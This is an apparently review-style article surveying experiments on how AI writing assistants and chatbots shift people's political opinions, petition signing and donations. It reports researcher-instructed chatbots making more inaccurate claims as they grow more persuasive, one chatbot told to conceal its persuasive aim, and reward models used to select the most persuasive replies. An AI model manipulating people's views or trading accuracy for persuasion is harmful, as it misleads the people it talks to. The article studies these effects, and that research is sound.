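Warnings do work in some other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI that gave wrong advice on classifying tissue samples, a task with right answers. In conversations, a model is also less persuasive when people think it is politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

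Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning may have to appear alongside the biased text. The closest test so far is in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), where 669 British people wrote political paragraphs and then edited an AI version until it reflected their opinion. Some had to click through a warning, for example that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, before editing and again before choosing between the two versions. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it to their own. But the experiment didn't measure whether the writers' own opinions changed.

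### Three possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that the assistant suggests arguments the writer hadn't thought of. The first experiment tested this with a list of arguments, which had a weaker effect than the assistant, so information alone probably can't explain the whole shift. But people may have paid less attention to the list, which is easy to skim. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that suggestions were on screen for about 110 of the roughly 250 seconds people spent writing. So the comparison shows that arguments are more persuasive when they appear during writing, but this could be because people write them down or because they spend longer looking at them.

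Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the suggestions changed writers' opinions by giving them new information. Essays leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas new arguments should convince people gradually. This is weak evidence, because the first sentence may contain words the writer accepted from the assistant, and that sentence doesn't show what the writer believed at that point.

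Suggestions might also change people's sense of what is normal or expected. Autocomplete usually offers likely words, so a writer might take a suggestion as a sign of what most people would say. Writers might also defer to an assistant that seems to be an expert. Most participants in the 2023 experiment considered the assistant knowledgeable, even when it disagreed with them, but their comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to go along with it. The researchers didn't ask what participants thought other people believed, so the experiment provides little evidence for or against this explanation.

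The third explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing. Williams-Ceci described three versions to Dolan. People may adjust their opinion to match what they wrote because the mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may infer their opinion from their own text, as an outside reader would (self-perception). Or the assistant's arguments may be the ones that come to mind when they answer the survey (biased scanning).

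If self-persuasion requires copying the assistant's words, it doesn't easily explain the people who accepted no suggestions. But a rejected suggestion can still affect what people write. In the 1,291 sessions, people who had seen a suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, had 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. Some of this is surely reverse causation, because the assistant continues the writer's text, so someone already writing about addiction will get suggestions about it. The interviews fit biased scanning best. One writer said the suggestions turned their thoughts toward the disadvantages of social media, and that they "started thinking less about the pros".

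Williams-Ceci says the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. A better test would be to show a third group the same suggestions for just as long, without asking them to write anything. If their opinions shifted as much as the writers' did, writing would not be necessary for the effect.

### From edited posts to collective opinion

Ordinary assistants can change the opinion in a text when they edit it, even without a hidden instruction to take a side. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft or improve social media posts from human-written texts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's meaning. Software scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the bias of an edit was the new text's score minus the original's.

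All the models introduced bias on at least some topics. When Google's Gemma 3 improved Twitter posts, it made them more favourable on every topic except atheism. These topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the bias may be a general tendency to make posts more positive. The opinions that models gave when asked correlated only moderately with the bias in their edits (0.41). The models tended to be favourable to atheism when asked, but their edits made posts about it less favourable. Software scored each text by comparing it with examples for and against the topic, and no human readers checked whether the edited posts seemed different.

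Röttger and colleagues used human readers and also found that AI editing changes how opinions come across. In their main experiment, 1,501 people wrote political paragraphs and received versions by ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. Readers rated the opinions in the AI-assisted versions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. The writers edited only 23 percent of the AI versions and preferred the AI version to their own 63 percent of the time. In a later experiment, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the human ones did.

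Tsirtsis and colleagues then asked what would happen if such edits affected a whole social network. They adapted a standard model of how opinions spread, in which people repeatedly update their opinion by averaging their original view with the views their contacts express:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of contacts' opinions, as edited by the AI

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight people give to their original view. In the simplest version, each edit pulls an opinion x toward a fixed point ν:

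edited opinion = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

Suppose that the average opinion starts at 0.5, that ν is 0.8 and that m is 0.9. A single edit raises the average opinion expressed by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03. But people who read the edited posts become slightly more favourable, the AI then edits their posts too, and the shift grows until stubbornness balances it. If everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, the final shift equals the effect of a single edit multiplied by

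(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.3, this factor is about 1.9 and the final average is 0.557. With λ = 0.1, the factor is 4.7 and the average is 0.642. With λ = 0.6, the factor is 0.6, so the final shift is smaller than the effect of one edit. The effect is therefore amplified only if people give enough weight to what others say.

The formula is mathematically proven for the model, but the model may not describe real people. The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using edits estimated from Gemma 3's behaviour. When 60 percent of users had the AI edit every post about abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the effect of a single edit. But the researchers chose the users' starting opinions, their stubbornness and the share who used the AI. The 8.9 figure is also a ratio, so the shift itself could be small.

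The model leaves out influences that could make the real effect smaller, such as news from outside the network and readers who discount polished posts. The real effect could also be larger, because an edit in the model changes only what other people read, while the writing experiments suggest that it may also change the writer's own opinion. The researchers propose measuring the effect in a large study of users on a real platform. LinkedIn would have been an obvious choice before it discontinued its AI tool for improving posts in 2026.

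## How far persuasive conversations move opinions and actions

In the experiments on summaries and writing suggestions, the AI's side was hidden in text that people were reading or writing for some other purpose. Other researchers test overt persuasion, in which a chatbot discusses one issue with a person and openly argues for one side, and these effects tend to be larger. A conversation of six to fourteen minutes can move people by 10 points or more on a 100-point scale, although the shifts in an American presidential race were under 4 points. Most of the effect fades within months. Researchers have also begun to measure what people do afterwards, such as signing a petition or giving money.

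### Early experiments with single messages

Most early experiments tested single short texts rather than conversations. Researchers gave some participants a text written by a model and others a text written by a human, then compared the results, mainly to see whether the model could match a human writer. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues did this with propaganda in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), using GPT-3 texts of under 200 words. Other teams tested GPT-3 on vaccination messages and policy arguments.

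*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the seven studies that met its criteria by May 2025, covering 17,422 participants and twelve comparisons between AI and human persuaders. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference that chance could easily explain. Because the studies compared AI with humans, a difference near zero doesn't mean that nobody was persuaded.

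The results also vary widely around the average. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about three quarters of the variation among the twelve results came from real differences between the experiments and the rest from chance. The model, the format (one message or a conversation) and the topic each had no significant effect alone. Together they accounted for 82 percent of the real variation, but a good fit is easy to get with only twelve results. It's also hard to tell whether any improvement came from newer models or from the conversation format, because every experiment with GPT-3 used a single message and every experiment with a Claude model used a conversation.

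Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The large British study that Simon describes later found a clear advantage for conversations.

### Election experiments in three countries

The best-known experiments on persuasive conversations took place during real election campaigns. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published them in Nature in December 2025 as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. They recruited 2,306 Americans in late August and early September 2024, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, and asked them to rate their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale and explain it in writing. The researchers randomly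 assigned each person to talk to a chatbot that argued for Harris or one that argued for Trump, and gave the chatbot that person's explanation.

Each conversation had three rounds of messages (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025) and took about six minutes. The researchers had instructed the model to be respectful and stick to facts. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

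Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* gives the second figure as "more than two points." People who already supported the chatbot's candidate became slightly more supportive. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about the candidates' personalities.

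Waldron adds that the 3.9-point shift is roughly four times the effect of advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. An ordinary advertisement's effect would therefore be about 1 point, only slightly smaller than the Trump chatbot's.

The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland, where the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before the 2025 elections. The chatbots moved opposition voters there by about 10 points. The researchers also asked people whom they would vote for right then. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told AFP that about 10 percent of people in Canada and Poland changed their answer after the conversation, compared with about 4 percent in the United States (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). He noted that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

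Rand attributes the gap between countries to how much Americans already knew about Trump and Harris. The chatbots persuade mainly by presenting facts and arguments, so people who have already heard most of them have less to learn. Canadian campaigns are short, so voters there had probably heard fewer.

An experiment in Massachusetts fits this explanation. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift of all came when about 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Smithsonian magazine puts the shift at roughly 10 to 14 points. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points when the chatbot argued for the measure. Scientific American also reports that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. But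 the experiments differed in much more than how familiar the choice was. Few people identify with a party's position on psychedelics, for example, so weak partisanship could explain the result as well as lack of knowledge does.

A month later, about a third of the effect in the United States remained, which for the Harris chatbot would be 1.3 points. Rand told AFP that effects lasting a month are "comparatively rare" in social science.

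Most of what the chatbots said was accurate, but in all three countries those that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, even though both had instructions to be factual. Rand attributes this to the training data, since right-leaning content on the internet tends to be less accurate. The false claims don't seem to explain why the chatbots were persuasive. Petrova writes that chatbots that made more inaccurate claims were not necessarily better at changing minds, and in the United States the chatbot arguing for Trump was both less accurate and less persuasive.

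### Chatbots compared with campaign advertisements

Lin and colleagues' comparison with advertisements is rough because they took their advertising figure from earlier experiments with other participants. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested chatbots and an advertisement in the same experiment. Their two experiments included a total of 19,145 Americans and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

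The first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. In some conversations, the chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. In others, it argued against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. On immigration, another group watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for the tuition policy, and a placebo group watched a video unrelated to politics. The table shows how many percentage points each treatment added to the share of people who took the side it argued for.

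| Treatment | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Average of the four chatbots | 20.3 | 13.6 |
| Campaign advertisement | 13.5 | 5.9 |

These numbers are percentage points, not scale points, so they aren't directly comparable to the American results of Lin and colleagues, which look far smaller. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement on a five-point scale, then counted how many agreed at all.

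The chatbots clearly outperformed the advertisement on immigration. The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers moved those participants into the placebo group and instead used a result from an earlier experiment, in which a similar advertisement had an effect of 9.7 points. They then adjusted that figure for differences between the two samples, which reduced it to 5.9 points. The adjustment considerably widens the chatbots' lead, although they would be ahead even without it.

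The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and no advertisement. The chatbot always argued against the participant's own view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was again the most persuasive, with an average effect of 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The order was the same on both issues. On the minimum wage, where the estimates were most precise, Claude's effect was 6 points larger than Grok's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were too close to separate. The chatbots followed their instructions in nearly every conversation, though Claude once refused to take a side and discussed both instead.

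The direction of the argument mattered more than the choice of model. Chatbots arguing for the liberal position had effects of 16.9 to 26.2 points, compared with 7.9 to 11.9 for those arguing for the conservative one. Lin and colleagues' chatbots were also more persuasive for Harris than for Trump. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, participants were not randomly assigned to an argument. Opponents of a policy heard the case for it, and supporters heard the case against, so the results don't show that language models argue better for the left. Conservatives who take paid online surveys may be easier to move than liberals who do, or the liberal side may have had better arguments on these two issues.

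Chen and colleagues conclude that recent progress in AI has made models substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is an earlier experiment with an older Claude model, which found no clear difference between a chatbot and an advertisement. But they didn't test old and new models side by side, so some of the change could come from differences in the participants or the advertisements.

The lead over advertisements also doesn't show that AI argues better than people do. A typical conversation had seven turns, and the chatbot wrote over 600 words, which take two or three minutes to read. The advertisement lasted a minute at most and could not answer questions. A campaign deciding how to spend its money may want this comparison, but researchers who want to know whether the AI itself is better have to compare it with human persuaders who get equally long conversations.

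### A contest with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets of persuasion. Three measured attitudes and the fourth measured donations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, conducted the research with several universities.

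In the attitude experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with either an AI or a human, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

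The researchers tried hard to find good human opponents:

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans (points) | Lead of the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

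The tournament began with 1,154 members of the public and eliminated the least persuasive in each of four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves and spent an average of about eight hours preparing, for which the researchers paid them. They could also win prizes of up to £1,000, and their pay per conversation rose the closer they came to matching the AI's effect. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

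The AI's lead over every group was statistically significant. Its lead over debaters before coaching was 4.6 points if the AI's results from all three experiments are pooled, as in most of the table, and 6.0 points if the debaters are compared only with the AI in their own experiment. The second method is fairer for judging the coaching, and it shows that the lead shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they were 1.0 point more persuasive, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so it isn't clear that the coaching helped.

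Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the human average hid anyone more persuasive than the AI. The best individual estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. Most persuaders had at most a couple of dozen conversations, too few to measure one person's ability well, so the researchers' main method pulls each estimate toward the group's average, which also makes an exceptional person harder to spot. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.

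People were also more likely to change sides after talking to an AI. Among those who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

The contest's format favored the AI. Everyone had to type to a stranger in strict turns, and humans could not paste in prepared text or begin a reply while waiting for the other person's message. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Debaters and canvassers have presumably spent most of their careers speaking, and the experiment can't show how they would have done on a doorstep or on the phone. It does establish that leading models beat skilled and motivated people at persuading strangers by text, which is how many campaigns already contact voters.

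In September 2026, 2,782 of the participants rated the same proposals again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger.

This is the longest follow-up of AI persuasion so far. An effect that is still there after ten months is hard to dismiss as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear, but about six sevenths of it had gone by then. A campaign that held such conversations in January would have little effect left by November unless it repeated them, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The follow-up also wasn't preregistered, and the interval around the remaining 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so the lasting effect could be very small.

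### Donations and petitions

Participants give up nothing when they change their answer on a survey scale. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. A control group had a conversation about something else.

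On average, people who talked with a canvasser donated 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked with the AI donated 21.3 pence more. The AI was more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Part of it came from more people donating, with the share 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and the rest came from larger donations.

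The sum was small, and participants had only just received it. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave. This may not matter much to a charity, which already has the first donation, but a campaign that wants a vote on a particular day can't rely on an effect that may have faded by then.

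In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied more explicitly political behaviour in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant was randomly assigned one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, proportional representation, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. A chatbot tried to persuade them to sign and was instructed not to reveal this aim, while a control group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling. Conversations took seven minutes on average. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

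The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (8,000 participants) and by 19.7 points in the second (9,950 responses).

It's not obvious why the effect grew in the second experiment, which used newer models, some different petitions and several new strategies meant to get people to act. The new strategies explain only part of the increase, because one set of instructions, which told the model to provide information about the issue, was used in both experiments and its effect also rose, from about 12 points to 16.

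Effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, people who had talked about the petition gave 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind it, or 4.9 percent of the bonus. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave money with that organisation when they could redirect it to another charity. In a third task, they could raise money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and they made 2.3 more clicks than the control group. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty.

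Signing a real petition is much better evidence of influence than a survey answer, but the comparison favors the AI because the control group discussed recycling or antibiotics and heard no appeal. Any request to sign, including a leaflet or an email, might have produced some of the extra signatures. The researchers reviewed other petition experiments and found that the AI's effects were similar to those of other methods, such as face-to-face canvassing, and in many cases larger. But those experiments involved other causes and other people, so we can't tell from the review how much of the effect depends on using an AI.

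### Opinions and actions do not move together

Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the chatbots that changed opinions most also collected the most petition signatures. Their first experiment tested 15 combinations of model and instructions. Each combination's effect on support for the petition was practically uncorrelated with its effect on signing (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18, which is also indistinguishable from zero.

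Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a combined strategy that let the model choose among all the others raised it by 23.7 points.

How well a model or strategy changes opinions predicts little about how well it produces signatures. This finding compares versions of a chatbot, not individuals, so the people who signed may still have been the ones who changed their minds.

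With only 15 combinations, the measured correlation of 0.05 between effects on opinion and effects on signing is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies the range is wider still. Each combination had only around 430 participants, so random error in the individual effects would also push the correlation toward zero. But the same method did detect a strong correlation (0.87) between how much people said they had learned and how much their opinions changed, although reported learning was also unrelated to signing. A strong link between effects on opinion and on behaviour would therefore probably have shown up, but a moderate one could have gone unnoticed.

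The most likely explanation is that the conversations affected opinions and signing in different groups of people. In further analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect on opinions was concentrated among people who had not already supported the petition, and the effect on signing among those who had.

Political scientists call the first of these persuasion and the second mobilisation. Suppose one participant thinks facial recognition is useful to the police and rates a petition against it 2 out of 7. After the conversation she rates it 4, but that is only neutral, so she has no reason to sign. Another participant already rated the petition 7 but had never acted on his view. The chatbot can't raise his rating, but it can remind him that signing takes a minute. A survey of attitudes would record a large effect on her and none on him, while a count of signatures would show the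 opposite.

The other experiments on attitudes show the same pattern. Lin and colleagues' chatbots had their strongest effect on people who opposed the candidate, and in the contest with experts, the AI's lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal. Part of this is surely arithmetic, because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise only 5 points. For the petitions, the researchers checked whether such a ceiling could explain the difference and concluded it could not.

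Persuasion and mobilisation are also worth different amounts to a campaign. If a chatbot convinces someone to switch from one main candidate to the other, the margin between them changes by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains one. If it gets a supporter to vote who would have stayed at home, the margin changes by one. Mobilisation can still be the better choice if supporters are easier to reach and more willing to talk. The petition experiments suggest that chatbots are good at mobilising people, but signing an online petition takes far less effort than going to vote, and none of these experiments measured whether anyone voted.

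Most studies have measured only attitudes, so they may be a poor guide to which uses of AI would change what people do. They may also have missed people who already agree with a cause and need only some encouragement to act.

### Paid conversations

The participants in all these election, advertising, expert and petition experiments were paid, about £12 an hour in the two sets of British experiments. They had agreed to give their time before they knew what the chatbot would argue, and leaving early meant abandoning a paid task.

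Paying participants affects the comparison with advertisements most. An advertisement can reach people who never asked for it, while a conversation needs their cooperation. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on immigration, the chatbots moved 20.3 percent of people and the advertisement moved 13.5 percent. If these figures held outside the study, a campaign would need about two people to finish a conversation for every three who watched the advertisement to move the same number of people. On the minimum wage, where the advertisement was weaker, it would need a little over two for every five. But viewers also skip or ignore advertisements, and the participants who watched the advertisement in the study were paid too.

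Payment may change both how many people take part and who they are. People who sign up for online studies are used to reading arguments on a screen and answering questions about them. Someone who would never agree to discuss politics with a chatbot might resist its arguments more strongly, or might follow politics so little that the arguments are new and therefore persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI beat human persuaders in nearly every group they examined, whether defined by age, politics or other traits, but everyone in those groups had volunteered.

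## What makes an AI conversation more or less persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested which features of a chatbot make its arguments for a policy more persuasive. This is the large British study that Simon describes, published in *Science* in December 2025. They randomly varied the size of the model, whether it told stories or listed statistics, and how much information it had about the person it was talking to. The chatbots that made the most factual claims in a conversation tended to be the most persuasive, and more of their claims were wrong.

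The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025. They included 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Each time, participants answered questions about a political issue on a 0–100 scale, talked about it with a language model that was trying to persuade them, and answered the questions again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. Participants could stop after two turns and still receive their full fee, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The average conversation moved their answers 9.4 points relative to a control group. The table shows how much each change added.

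| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, same size | 3.5 |
| Reward model added to an open model | 2.3 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.6 |
| Reward model added to a commercial model | 0.6 |
| Details about the person | 0.4 |

The advantage of conversation may not last. Among people who answered again a month later, the effect of talking with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, while the effect of reading a 200-word message it wrote had fallen from 6.1 to 3.0. The later effects are nearly equal, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap of about a point.

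### Model size and ordinary training

Larger models are more persuasive, up to a point. The smallest, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with half a billion parameters, moved people by 1.2 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, moved them by 8.7. To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave most of the open models identical post-training on ordinary conversations. Among these, each tenfold increase in training computation added 1.8 points.

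Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, more training computation did not clearly increase persuasiveness. A tenfold increase added an estimated 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Grok 3 probably took about twelve times as much computation to train as GPT-4o, but it moved people's opinions by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, apparently the same size, moved them by 8.6.

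OpenAI's changes over those seven months therefore increased the model's persuasiveness by slightly more than the 3.2 points expected from a hundredfold increase in computation. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, and nothing suggests that it intended this effect. This is a reason to test each new version of an assistant, even if the provider describes it as a minor update.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

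The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Their more successful method used a reward model, as in ordinary post-training. This second model scored possible replies by predicting how far each would move the person's opinion.

The reward model was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations in which the researchers knew what the person thought afterwards. At every turn of a new conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent only the one that the reward model scored highest. The model that wrote the drafts stayed the same. Suppose someone says that a congestion charge would ruin small shops. One draft sympathises, another describes a shopkeeper who changed her mind, and a third cites sales figures from a city with a charge. The chatbot sends the third if the reward model predicts that it will leave the person most favourable to the charge.

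With this method, a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 5.9 points to 9.0. This is the 51 percent improvement in the study's headline results, and it comes from the weakest model the researchers tried the method on. The large Llama model improved by 28 percent, from 7.6 points to 9.8. Commercial models improved by only about 6 percent on average, possibably because their drafts were so similar that the reward model had little to choose from. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

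The method is of limited use to someone who already has access to a leading model. It matters more for people who lack that access or want to avoid a company's safeguards, because it made the small Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### Instructions

The simplest way to change how a chatbot argues is to tell it. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote eight sets of instructions, most of them based on theories of persuasion, and assigned one to each conversation at random. The basic version said only "Be as persuasive as you can". Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average effect over the three experiments from 8.3 points to 10.6, or 27 percent. The results of the third experiment, which used only commercial models, are typical except that the differences are larger:

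| Instruction | Effect compared with the basic instruction (points) | Checkable claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Basic instruction | | 4.3 |
| Tell stories | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Show that other people agree | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −1.8 | 2.1 |
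| Listen first, then argue (deep canvassing) | −3.5 | 2.4 |

Deep canvassing was the least persuasive strategy tested, although human canvassers have used it successfully on doorsteps. The researchers suggest that people may find an AI less empathic, which would make listening less effective for a chatbot than for a human visitor. The ranking may therefore not hold for human persuaders. It also applies only to opinions, since information was a comparatively poor way to get people to act in the petition experiments.

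### Personal details and active engagement

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring an AI's arguments to each person, which many people worry about, added 0.4 points of persuasion on average and never more than 1 point. They tested several methods. In the simplest, the model received the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it. In others, the training of the chatbot or its reward model also drew on details such as age, party and political knowledge. With so many participants, the researchers could be fairly sure that the gain from personalisation was real, but it is small compared with the gains from other factors.

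Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from personalisation. In May 2024 they ran two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, in which GPT-4 argued against each person's view of immigration or of politics in school teaching. Some people read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their background and opinions. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly, and a fourth had a "motivational interview", in which it asked questions meant to help people find their own reasons to change. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

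Nearly all the versions moved people by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message did no better than the generic one. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they would have missed a gain of 0.4 points. The two studies are therefore compatible on personalisation.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues reported more favourable results for personalisation in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). Participants rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their political ideology, and said they would give slightly more money to a politician who used them. But people who rate a message as persuasive haven't necessarily changed their minds, and it is easier to persuade people with a message that matches their ideology than with one that argues against it.

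The two studies conflict on whether conversation helps. Argyle and colleagues expected it to, because a prominent theory holds that people who engage actively with an argument, by questioning it and raising objections, are persuaded more deeply and for longer. They found no advantage, although their experiments could have detected one as large as in the British study. Their conversations were short and they used an older model, but nobody has shown that either difference explains the conflicting results. The British follow-up doesn't support the theory either, since after a month people kept half of the effect of a static message but only 36 percent of the effect of a conversation.

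Argyle and colleagues also asked whether people had become more willing to see those who disagreed with them as reasonable and worthy of respect. Mostly they had not, even though their opinions had moved toward the other side.

### More claims and less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information. They measured the amount of information by counting checkable claims, such as that a policy costs £2 billion a year. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 of these claims from the chatbots' messages, and a version with web search then rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. The researchers counted claims rated above 50 as accurate.

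Using one AI to check others is risky, so two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 of the messages by hand. Their claim counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings at 0.84. This is good agreement, but all 198 messages came from a single model, and GPT-4o's checks may have been less reliable for other models' messages.

The instructions that produced more claims were generally more persuasive (a correlation of 0.77), and each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. With only eight instructions, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. The reward model also increased the number of claims where it increased persuasion, but had little effect on either in most commercial models. Among all the versions tested, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the explainable differences in persuasion.

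Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. Using the reward model reduced accuracy by only about 2 points.

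The researchers then picked out the 500 conversations that they predicted would be most persuasive, given the model, instructions, training and personalisation. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and moved those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. The chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which nearly seven (30 percent) were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, of which about one (16 percent) was inaccurate, in an average conversation.

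False claims may be a side effect of making so many claims, or they may be part of what persuades people. The researchers told the large Llama model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than when told to use real facts. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it barely tested the effect of false claims. Comparing all the versions in the study gives better evidence. Among versions that made the same number of claims, those with more false claims were not more persuasive.

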